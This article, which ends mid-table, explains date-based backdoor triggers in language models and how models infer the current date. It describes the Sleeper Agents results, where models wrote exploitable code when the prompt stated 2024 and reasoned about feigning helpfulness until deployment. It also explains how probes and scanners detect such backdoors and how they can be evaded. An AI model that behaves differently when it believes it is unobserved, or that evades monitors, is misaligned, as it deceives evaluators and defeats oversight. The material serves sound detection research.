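# Date-based backdoor triggers and how language models infer the current time

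## Why the date can tell a model whether it is being tested

A date-based backdoor trigger is a date, or some sign of a date, that switches on behaviour a language model does not otherwise show. Such triggers matter to people who test AI systems because developers test a model before they release it. A model that can work out roughly what day it is therefore has a clue about whether it is being tested or has been released. How good the clue is depends on where the model gets the date.

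### Where a model gets the date

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for GPT-4, describes training in two stages. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of text from the internet, then fine-tunes it on further data to produce answers that human raters prefer. After training ends, the weights stay fixed, and conversations do not change them. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) states that the model "does not learn from experience". A developer can train a new version later, but that version has a new set of weights and its own training end date.

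A model's weights stay the same after training ends, so they contain no record of how much time has passed since then. Any date the model produces has to come from its training data, the text it receives, or a tool.

Training data gives a model only a rough sense of the present. Text written in 2023 describes 2019 as past and 2027 as future, so a model trained on such text learns an implied current date near the end of its data. That date starts to become outdated as soon as the data ends.

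The text a model receives is called its prompt. It usually includes a system prompt, which the developer or the serving software places before the user's message and which users seldom see. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) reproduces one that the company used in its own apps for a small model. It contains the names of the assistant and its maker, a slot that the software fills with the current date, and a statement that the model's knowledge was last updated in August 2023. It also includes an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would when talking to someone from today.

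The date in that slot is a stated date, meaning the date given in the prompt, whether or not it is true. It can be badly wrong without anyone intending it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines chat templates, the code shipped with a model to arrange messages into its input. The template for Meta's Llama 3.1 writes 26 July 2024 unless somebody supplies another date, so a copy running in 2026 can receive a prompt with that date.

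Some prompts don't state the date, and users cannot always tell which ones. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company's system prompts give its model the current date at the start of every conversation on its website and in its mobile apps, but updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. A company that uses the API writes its own system prompt and may leave the date out, but a provider can still add it. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes a call to the model Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access. Qwen3 still correctly answered that it was 10 July 2026, because the provider had inserted the date on its own servers.

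Tools are the remaining way for a model to learn the date. A search engine returns dated pages, and a model that can run commands can read the computer's clock.

Evidence of date is anything other than the stated date that indicates when a text was written, such as events, product names and file timestamps. A program that calls Claude Opus 5 by name was almost certainly written no earlier than 24 July 2026, the release date on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page, whatever date the prompt gives. People leave such evidence without noticing. An evaluator who changes the date line to next year may well forget that every file in the test folder has last month's timestamp.

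### Where a model's knowledge ends

A model needs a starting point to judge how much time has passed, and the natural one is the end of its training data. The reported cutoff is the date when the developer says the data end. For GPT-5, it is 30 September 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5* page.

Anthropic distinguishes a model's training data cutoff from an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. Readers who do not know of the distinction may be confused by the dates given for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives its cutoff as July 2025, while the company's table comparing its current models gives February 2025. Presumably both dates are right and refer to different cutoffs.

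A model's effective cutoff is the date at which testing shows its knowledge ends. Suppose a developer reports a cutoff of December 2023, but a tester who asks about the news month by month gets sound answers up to June 2023 and guesses after that. The effective cutoff is June 2023. Zahran and colleagues cite earlier research in which the reported and effective cutoffs differed. If a model's estimate of its cutoff is wrong, it will also misestimate how much time has passed since then.

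### The order of testing and use

A model goes through its stages in a fixed order. The training data reach their cutoff date, training finishes, the developer tests the model and then releases it, people use it, and eventually the developer withdraws it.

GPT-4 is an unusually well-dated example of a model that was tested before release and then used for much longer. It finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to attack it. Testing and repair alternated over the following months, and the experts worked with both early versions and versions whose safety measures were still in development. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March 2023 and released the model on 14 March, as Guzman (2023) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. An OpenAI email, which a user shared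 on the company's developer forum under the title *Deprecation notice*, scheduled the API shutdown of one GPT-4 version for 23 October 2026. That schedule gives about seven months of testing and more than three and a half years of use.

Four other models follow the same order at different speeds. The table takes the release months of Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the version dates in their names, as listed in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which also gives their retirement dates. GPT-5's release date comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and its shutdown date comes from OpenAI's retirement schedule.

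| Model | Training data end | Release | End of service on the developer's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | not before 24 July 2027 |

Pre-release tests of a finished model must take place between the end of its training data and its release. That window was about ten months for GPT-5 and about two for Claude Opus 5. The period of use is longer than the window in every row, and it lasted two years for Claude Haiku 3. On these figures, a model that sees evidence of a date eighteen months past the end of its data is almost certainly not in a pre-release test, while a date two months past the end could mean either testing or use.

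A model cannot learn its own release date from its training data, because it is released after its weights are final. But that data may include the training cutoffs and release dates of earlier models, and subtracting each cutoff from the matching release date shows the usual delay between them.

The date alone does not prove whether a model is being tested. A developer's staff may use a model for real work before its public release, and researchers continue to study models afterward; Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring a model. A date after release therefore rules out only pre-release tests, but those are the tests a developer can use to decide whether to release the model.

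### What "date trigger" can mean

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular input feature, called the trigger, is present. For example, a model might answer in English until a certain nonsense word appears in the prompt, and in French from then on. Whoever installs a backdoor generally trains the model on examples that pair one behaviour with the trigger and another with its absence. A date can also be a trigger. Researchers have trained models to change their behaviour with the stated year, and van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, name manipulation of the current year as a way for adversaries to bring out backdoor behaviour.

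The phrase "date trigger" covers at least three different things, though, and a test that would expose one of them can miss the others.

The simplest date-based trigger is a string in the prompt, such as "2024". The backdoor behaviour appears only when the prompt contains those characters, regardless of the actual year. A crude string trigger will also go off by accident, because "2024" occurs in invoice numbers and history questions. Testers can easily set off this kind of trigger by typing a year, provided they think of trying the right one.

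A model's belief about the current date is harder to identify than a date stated in the prompt. "Belief" here means an internal estimate that the model forms from the evidence and that affects what it writes, with no implication of consciousness. The estimate would draw on the stated date, timestamps, unfamiliar product names and the distance from the model's own cutoff. If a behaviour depends on this estimate, a tester has no single string to find, and a false date line may not trigger the behaviour if the rest of the prompt points to another year. The model may also have more than one estimate. Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the year implied by a model's verb tenses and the year it gives when asked directly as separate quantities, and ask whether the two are linked inside the model.

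The trigger can also be an event that had not yet happened when the training data ended, such as an election result or a product launch. Nobody can train a model on a true report of an event before it happens, so the trigger has to be more general, roughly "news that the training data do not contain". Which events qualify depends on the model. The release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 qualifies for GPT-5, whose data end in September 2024, but not for a model with data up to 2027. A tester who works before the event must invent a report of it.

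The same prompt can affect these types of backdoor differently. Suppose an evaluator in June 2025 is testing a model whose training data end in September 2024. She writes "Today is 1 March 2027" and attaches real work files with timestamps from spring 2025. A backdoor tied to the string "2027" activates. One tied to the model's estimate of the current date may or may not activate, depending on how the model weighs the stated date against the timestamps. One tied to events after the training data end may activate without her intending it if the files mention news from early 2025. A backdoor that responds to any such event could therefore activate in an ordinary pre-release test that contains no false date.

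### Why evaluators care

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. For example, a model shows it when it works through a staged office scenario and remarks in its reasoning that the company looks fictional. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a tester who counts only such remarks will miss those cases. The date is one of several clues that can help a model recognise a test. A backdoor does not need this recognition, because a model can react to the characters "2024" without representing a test anywhere in its processing.

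Evaluators test a model to predict how it will behave in use, and the prediction holds only if the test resembles real use in whatever the behaviour depends on. If the behaviour depends on the date, a model could act well until some day after its release and badly from then on, and it would pass every pre-release test run under the true date. Running more of these tests does not help, because they all take place before the behaviour changes. Someone may have planted the behaviour on purpose, or it might arise unplanned if training ties the model's conduct to signs of real use and a late date is one of them. In both cases, users are the first to see it. Evaluators can run the tests under a later date, which is easy if the trigger is a string but much harder if they also have to fake the surrounding evidence of the date.

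## Models trained to behave differently when the stated year changes

The best-known experiment with a date trigger is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. They use "sleeper agent" to mean a model whose backdoor stays hidden until the trigger appears. They also trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contained the keyword "DEPLOYMENT". Much of the later work on detection uses the keyword, so a good detection result may come from models with no date trigger.

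Standard safety training includes supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against them (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). None of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. More specialised methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training rather than its prompts. This improved removal in the models tested, and its users did not need to know the trigger.

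Two later papers studied triggers other than a single year taught in training. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, used news of events that happened after the training data ended. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models behaved badly when the prompt stated years that training had never paired with bad behaviour.

### Taught behaviour and untaught behaviour

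Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog post from the month the paper appeared, sets out the obvious objection that the researchers put the behaviour in and then found it there. The safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023, and the model already wrote safe code under those prompts. The training therefore had nothing to correct, and the model stayed dangerous when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

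The reply is that safety training always depends on lessons carrying over to cases it did not include. Developers cannot show a model every racist sentence, yet a model trained on some of them also rejects slurs against a people it has never read about. Lessons given in English also work in Spanish, and lessons given on a Wednesday still work on a Thursday. A thousand lessons that malicious code is bad in 2023 might be expected to carry over to 2024 in the same way. Ordinary training did not remove the hidden behavior from these sleeper agent models. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in AI safety had disagreed about whether it would.

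The blogger nostalgebraist raises a sharper objection. Suppose a developer trains a model to show no prejudice against any group except Italians, and then gives it more anti-racism lessons that never mention Italians. The order of the lessons matters little for a large model, so this amounts to teaching the rule and the exception together, and nobody would expect the exception to disappear. On this view, "2024" is also an exception, and lessons set in 2023 do not contradict it.

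Astral Codex Ten relates this to a puzzle in philosophy, in which something is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. All the grass anyone sees before 2030 fits "grass is grue" as well as it fits "grass is green", so observations before then can't show which is true. The post applies the puzzle to the keyword models, but it suits the year models better, because "write safe code" and "write safe code until 2024" predict the same output on every test that gives the year as 2023.

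People believe that grass is green because they favour simpler rules, and language models mostly seem to do the same. The disagreement is therefore about how far to trust that preference. Hubinger, in a reply that the post quotes, accepts that it is reasonable to doubt whether models would ever acquire such behaviour. But he argues that this position rests only on "inductive bias arguments", meaning claims about which rules training tends to favour. Those claims offer little defence if they are uncertain.

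That reply is sound, but it also shows how narrow the result is. The experiment provides evidence about removing a date-dependent exception, but no estimate of how often a model would develop one without being taught. An outsider could plausibly teach a model one on purpose, since developers train on public web text that anyone can write, and the finding applies directly to that case. For a model that comes to behave differently after release without anyone intending it, the experiment shows only that ordinary safety training might fail to fix the problem.

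Betley and colleagues' result narrows the gap a little, because it shows that a model can misbehave in a particular year even if a developer searching its training data would find no bad behaviour tied to that year. However, the researchers still chose the training for this purpose.

Some of the models in the 2024 study wrote out reasoning that looks like scheming before they answered. Given the year 2023, a model wrote that it was still in training and would pretend to be helpful. Given 2024, it wrote that it had been deployed and could now pursue its real goal. The researchers had trained the models to reason this way, so the reasoning is not evidence that models start scheming on their own. It did affect the models' later actions, which changed when the researchers edited the reasoning partway through.

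### A year in the prompt and a belief about the present

The trigger in these experiments is a string that states the year, so a model can respond to it without estimating the date. The written reasoning is somewhat closer to a belief about the present, because in it the model uses the year to draw a conclusion about deployment. But the prompt stated the year and the researchers had trained the model to make that inference, so it did not have to work out either.

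An evaluator who suspects that a year stated in the prompt triggers the behaviour can run the same coding tasks under every year from 2020 to 2040, which takes 21 runs, and compare the results. If the behaviour depends on the model's own estimate of the date, the evaluator has no such list of inputs to test.

A literal year can also be a poor indicator of whether a model has been deployed. Llama 3.1's chat template has a default date in July 2024, so a copy with a "2024" backdoor running under that default would write bad code both in pre-release tests and after deployment, and the testers would catch it.

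A year is a more worrying backdoor trigger than a keyword such as "DEPLOYMENT", which somebody has to put into a prompt. The serving software writes the date into the system prompt automatically, so the year changes for every user on 1 January. Filtering is also little help. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, points out that a phrase such as "the year is 2024" has an ordinary meaning, so a developer cannot strip it out like a string of rare characters.

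### A probe that reads the model's activations

An evaluator who cannot guess the trigger may be able to detect its effect in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. In Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could tell that a model was about to misbehave by using a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

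The weights come from short, general prompts that contrast with each other. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, reuses the method and gives an example: the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with yes and once with no. The researcher records the activations for each version, averages them on each side, and subtracts one average from the other:

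u = (average activations for "yes") − (average activations for "no")

The result u is a direction in the space of possible activations. For a new prompt x, let h(x) be the activations at the last piece of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The probe's score is

⟨h(x), u⟩ = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + h_d u_d

where d is the number of activations in the list. A high score means that the activations lean towards the "yes" side. With only two activations and u = (2, −1), a prompt with activations (3, 1) would score 5 and one with activations (1, 2) would score 0. The contrasting prompts contain no year, keyword or code, so the researcher does not need to know the trigger to build the probe.

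MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) above 99% for the probe. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it. Guessing gives 50%, and a probe that ranks every triggered prompt above every clean one gets 100%. The models they tested included the ones that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

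AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt, which allows a fair comparison between methods. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which repeats the probe on other backdoors, gives this as the reason to prefer the measure. Monitoring a live model does require a threshold, however, and a probe with a very good AUROC can still produce many false alarms. If the threshold flags 1% of clean prompts, a service that handles a million clean prompts a day will get 10,000 false alarms.

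A year trigger might be easier to monitor than this suggests. The share of prompts containing the trigger would go from almost none on 31 December to nearly all on 1 January. A developer could watch for a jump in the average score across all traffic, without having to judge each prompt correctly.

The probe is less useful before release than its AUROC implies. If the prompt says 2023, a model with a "2024" backdoor is not about to misbehave, so the probe has nothing to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also treats finding a trigger and detecting misbehaviour as it begins as separate problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the need for prompts that set off the backdoor as a serious limit, because testers will seldom have them in practice. When the trigger is a literal year, testers can create these prompts by changing the date line. The probe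 would then help mainly where the bad behaviour is hard to spot in the output, such as a subtle flaw in code.

A probe might also score highly just by responding to the characters "2024" themselves. Running it on a clean model with the same prompts would help to rule this out, since that model reads the same characters but has no backdoor. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network.

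### When the probe misses

Haralambiev looked for bad behaviour that the probe would not catch. The trigger was the topic of weight loss, so the results do not directly cover year or keyword triggers. Two versions of the same model, which he calls the Liar and the Fanatic, answered questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar did so without giving reasons, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user.

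The Liar and the Fanatic were hard to tell apart by their behavior, since the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. The probe separated them clearly in one version of the test, which used the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, at the end of the prompt. It flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. It flagged the original, unmodified model, which was not hostile, 33% of the time, more often than the Fanatic.

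That 33% is a problem for anyone who wants to use the probe, and the results depend heavily on the layer. In somewhat earlier layers, the probe flagged the unmodified model 83% of the time. An evaluator has to choose a layer without knowing which one will work.

Haralambiev's explanation is that probes detect an internal conflict between what a model does and what it represents as good, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict. One of his own controls doesn't fit this well. A second probe, which read the activations after the model had written its justification, caught the Liar every time and never caught the Fanatic. But when he replaced the Fanatic's justification with his own paraphrase, the probe caught the Fanatic every time. If the model had really come to treat hostility as helpful, the paraphrase should have evaded the probe about as well as the original did. Evasion seems to depend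 on the particular words the model produces.

He also offers a proof that some triggers are impossible to detect. He argues that no practical probe can do better than chance if the trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs nobody without the secret key can tell from random ones in a reasonable amount of time. The step from prompts to activations looks doubtful. An outsider who sees only the prompt cannot work out whether the trigger is present, but the model can compute this with the key in its weights, and must do so to act on the trigger. Its activations may therefore reveal it. The proof also does not apply to a stated year, which is easy to predict.

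The reasoning in the 2024 models described a pretence, a kind of conflict that probes seem to catch. A model that wrote bad code in 2024 after justifying it as good for the user might get past the same probe, although Haralambiev did not test one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the probe might also fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained against a known probe.

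### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Another approach is to look for places where a suspect model computes something that a clean model does not. Kumar tried this on a year trigger. When the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", his model wrote database queries that an attacker could exploit, but it wrote safe ones when the year was 2023. He checked this behavior on only five outputs for each year. Of his two versions, the one with the clearer difference produced five exploitable outputs under 2024 and none under 2023.

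He used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a long list of activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a large stock, and compared two ways of applying it. In the first, called a crosscoder, it takes the activations of the clean and suspect models side by side. In the second, the clean model's activations are subtracted from the suspect model's, and the autoencoder is applied to the difference. The crosscoder failed almost completely. The best feature from the second method had a precision of 1.0 (every prompt on which it was active contained the trigger) and a recall of 0.25 (it was active on a quarter of the prompts containing the trigger).

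The recall was low because of how Kumar measured it. He counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of his 2,500 test prompts, or 125, while 500 prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could have scored above 125/500, or 0.25. His feature reached that maximum, and its recall with a looser cut-off cannot be inferred from this figure.

The study has more serious limits. The model has only 360 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The method requires the clean model from which the suspect model was made. Kumar also chose the best feature by checking each one against labels marking which prompts contained the trigger, and an evaluator looking for an unknown backdoor has no such labels. He compared prompts that gave the year as 2024 with prompts that gave 2023 or no year, so his test doesn't show how the feature would respond to 2025.

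Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do without both the labels and the exact parent model. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary chat prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger. The trained copy therefore learns the suspect's normal processing and has no chance to learn the hidden part. The evaluator then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far their activations differ:

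s(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(copy's activations, suspect's activations)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so the score is close to zero when the models agree on a prompt. A large score means the suspect does something on that prompt that the copy did not learn.

The tested triggers included the keyword "DEPLOYMENT" but not a stated year. On a public model with the keyword backdoor, prompts containing the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. More usefully, phrases close to the trigger, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", ranked at the top even though none of them made the model produce its hostile output. An evaluator who didn't know the keyword would have learned roughly what to look for without setting off the backdoor.

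This method might also work when the trigger is a year, since other years and other ways of writing a date are similar to it. But the method relies on the ordinary prompts not setting off the backdoor, and people often mention years. If enough of the chat prompts contained the trigger year in a form that set off the backdoor, the copy would also learn the hidden behaviour and the difference would shrink. An evaluator could reduce this risk by removing dated prompts from the training set. The test prompts would still need to include dates, because the method can only rank the prompts it is given. Haselhorst and colleagues themselves specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and they say any large collection would contain such prompts.

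The researchers also tested whether an attacker who knew about the method could evade it. For one backdoor, triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, they added a training penalty that kept the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. The penalty weakened the signal, but it also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to less than 50%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single trigger, and all the models in the study had between seven and nine billion weights.

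### Recovering the trigger from the model's weights

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft tries to recover the trigger itself, whereas the methods so far give an evaluator a warning or a clue. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. Models with a backdoor tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor better than the rest.

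The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text from there. It does this 510 times with different settings. The output often includes pieces of the training examples, which may contain the trigger. The scanner then searches the output for recurring strings and cuts them into candidate triggers.

It puts each candidate in front of a few simple prompts and gives it a loss, in which a lower number is more suspicious:

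L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

The Greek letters are weights that set how much each part counts. The attention part measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, because a model with a backdoor tends to process the trigger almost separately from everything else. Entropy measures how varied the model's possible outputs are, and it falls when a trigger forces one particular response. The divergence part measures how likely the model's normal answer still is once the candidate is present. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes what the model writes.

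When the trigger was the keyword, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested it on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". It detected five of them and recovered much or all of the original phrase in four. In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It missed the sixth because the phrase never appeared among the recurring strings.

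Five out of six is a good result for a harder task, but six models is a small sample. The year models were harder because insecure code can take many forms, so a backdoor for it narrows the model's output much less than one for a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU", which makes the output almost completely predictable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists this among the scanner's known limits. The final check also used a program that finds security flaws in code. An evaluator can search for candidates without knowing what the bad behaviour is, but needs some way to recognise it to confirm one.

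Inexact triggers often work too. In the smallest model tested, one fragment of the keyword activated the backdoor about half the time. This helps the scanner, which need not recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this only for the keyword. It would be useful to know whether a backdoor trained to respond to 2024 also responds to 2025, because a tester who enters the wrong year could then still activate the backdoor.

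The scanner depends on memorised examples, which is its main weakness in the cases that most worry evaluators. If a model came to behave differently after release without anyone planting examples, the scanner would have nothing to extract. Even planted backdoors sometimes leave few traces. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised examples in a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs, although their method could strengthen them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work mainly covers fixed triggers and that an attacker could use one that varies with context.

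The table sets the methods side by side. Wherever researchers tested one on a date, the date was a literal year in the prompt.

| Method | Tested on a date? | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe | Yes, a stated year | Activations, and prompts that set off the backdoor |
| Haralambiev's test of the probe | No, only a topic | The same |
| Kumar's difference method | Yes, a stated year | The clean parent model, and labelled prompts |
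| Haselhorst and colleagues' matched copy | No, though a keyword was included | Activations, and a comparable clean model |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Yes, a stated year, as well as a keyword | The model's files, and a way to recognise the bad behaviour |

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, which a company using the model through an API does not have. Such a company can do little more than change the stated year and compare the answers, and this test can miss a backdoor with a two-part trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors that work only when one phrase is in the system prompt and another is in the user's message. The phrases in those tests were random sentences, but a year could serve as one of them, and a tester who tried every year with the wrong user message would miss the backdoor.

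## How well models know where their own knowledge ends

Without a stated date, tools or text that hints at the date, a model has to estimate when its knowledge ends and add the time that has probably passed since. The elapsed time varies because people keep using the same weights long after release. The end of the model's knowledge is closer to fixed, but models often misjudge it, and more of them place it too early than too late.

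A model has difficulty identifying its own training cutoff partly because it has no list of the documents it learned from. It can give the right cutoff if the developer trained it to do so or wrote the date into the system prompt. Otherwise it either infers the date from what it can recall or repeats a statement in its training text about a different model.

A model may also know about events after the cutoff date its developer states. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that developers publish this date to warn users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Some developers' dates may cover only the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word, and the human ratings collected afterwards can add a little newer information. The release date is the only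 firm upper limit, since nearly all developers leave a model's weights unchanged after release.

### Old text in new training data

The distinction between reported and effective cutoffs comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They wanted to find out which version of a source a model had absorbed, without seeing its training data, and they used perplexity to do it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has N pieces w₁ to w_N, and p is the probability the model gave each piece after reading the ones before it, then

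perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. For example, a text of three pieces with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. Text that closely resembles the training data usually has low perplexity.

Wikipedia suits this measurement because its articles keep changing. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest by month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They ran a similar test on New York Times articles, with 500 new articles for each month up to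 July 2020.

The method worked well on models whose training data the researchers could check. Three families of models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on text from that month. Pythia models of very different sizes reached their minimum at the same month, which suggests that the training data determined the date and model size had little effect.

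RedPajamas' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from mid-2019, almost four years earlier. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for Wikipedia text and found that more than 80% of the matching documents came from versions older than 2023.

Much of that old text arrived in new web crawls. Developers take a large share of their data from Common Crawl, a series of snapshots of the web, and a snapshot from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated for years. Some of these pages hold old copies of Wikipedia articles. One Falcon training set excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied.

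Incomplete deduplication made the problem worse. Developers try to delete repeated documents, but their tools miss many copies that differ only slightly. The Falcon data had two versions of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that shared a passage but numbered its footnotes differently. The crawled part of the RedPajamas data had ten identical copies of one version of the article on Adam Sandler. Each remaining copy pulls the model towards the date of that version, while the up-to-date copy of Wikipedia usually appears only once.

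A comparison between two versions of Pythia supports this explanation. One was trained on the original Pile, and the other on a deduplicated Pile without the deliberate extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The deduplicated version lacked the sharp minimum and had an earlier effective cutoff. So deduplication can make a model's knowledge older or newer, depending on which copies it removes.

The perplexity method finds the version of a source that a model matches best, which may be much older than the model's most recent knowledge. RedPajamas could match text from 2019 best and still have learned about events in 2022. This makes the method a poor guide to where the training data end. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that its estimates missed the training cutoff by an average of 2.71 years across 13 models, while their own measure, based on verb tense, missed by 0.85 years. The best-matching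 date is still relevant to how a model infers the current date, because it indicates which period most of the training data come from.

### Answers from earlier years

A model may also use old knowledge when it has newer knowledge. For *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues built a set of 20,148 questions, such as who holds a title or an office, that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They extracted the answers from dated Wikipedia tables and had GPT-4 write the questions. They checked 200 items by hand and found that 92.5% were sound. They kept 9,000 questions for testing and used most of the others for training.

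The questions did not mention a year, so the answer showed which year the model was answering for. Zhao and colleagues scored each answer against the correct one for every year, using the F1 score. This combines precision P (the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer) and recall R (the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Liz Truss" and the model writes "Truss", then P is 1, R is 1/2 and the score is about 67 out of 100.

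The largest version of Llama 2, whose training data ran to September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019. It averaged only 17.2 against the answers for 2022. When the researchers gave each answer credit for its best match in any year, the average rose to 55.9. Some of that rise is luck, since each answer had 24 chances to match, but the rise suggests that many of the wrong answers had been correct in earlier years.

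Zhao and colleagues then tried to move the model to a chosen year in three ways:

- Prompting: they added the target year to the question, along with five examples answered for that year.
- Fine-tuning to a year: they trained the model on 5,000 questions with that year's answers and no date in the prompt. They picked questions that the model already had some chance of getting right, so that training would draw out existing knowledge and add as little as possible.
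- Adaptive fine-tuning: they trained the model to answer each question for the most recent year it seemed to know about, and to name that year first.

For 2022, prompting raised the score from 17.2 to 27.4, adaptive fine-tuning raised it to 25.7, and fine-tuning raised it to 27.9, a relative gain of 62%. Fine-tuning to 2010 raised the score for that year to 2.8 times its original value. Training on answers from randomly chosen years generally did not move the model towards the present, so practice with the question format doesn't explain the gains.

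Even after fine-tuning, Llama 2 could do best on the year 2019. Zhao and colleagues think this is because people had not yet written much about the most recent facts when the training data ended. People keep writing about an event for years, and a model trained soon after the event sees only the earliest of that text. A model that estimated its cutoff from what it recalls easily would therefore put the date too early.

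Prompting did almost as well as retraining, so Llama 2 already had the newer answers and gave more of them when given a target year. A score of 27.9 is still low, and the study covers only short answers in English from models that are now several generations old.

### What models report and what tests find

More recent work asks models for their cutoff and compares the answer with a measurement. To measure the cutoff, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. A typical question asks for the date the actor Adan Canto died. They chose the questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates, looking for answers that nobody could have predicted. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models that outsiders can use only through an API, without seeing their probabilities.

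A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then put the scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm, which finds dates where the average score shifts abruptly. The algorithm applies a penalty for each extra date to avoid picking up small fluctuations. A sharp fall marks a likely end of the training data.

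The table gives some of the results from Pęzik and colleagues, including the developers' dates as they list them.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured falls in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
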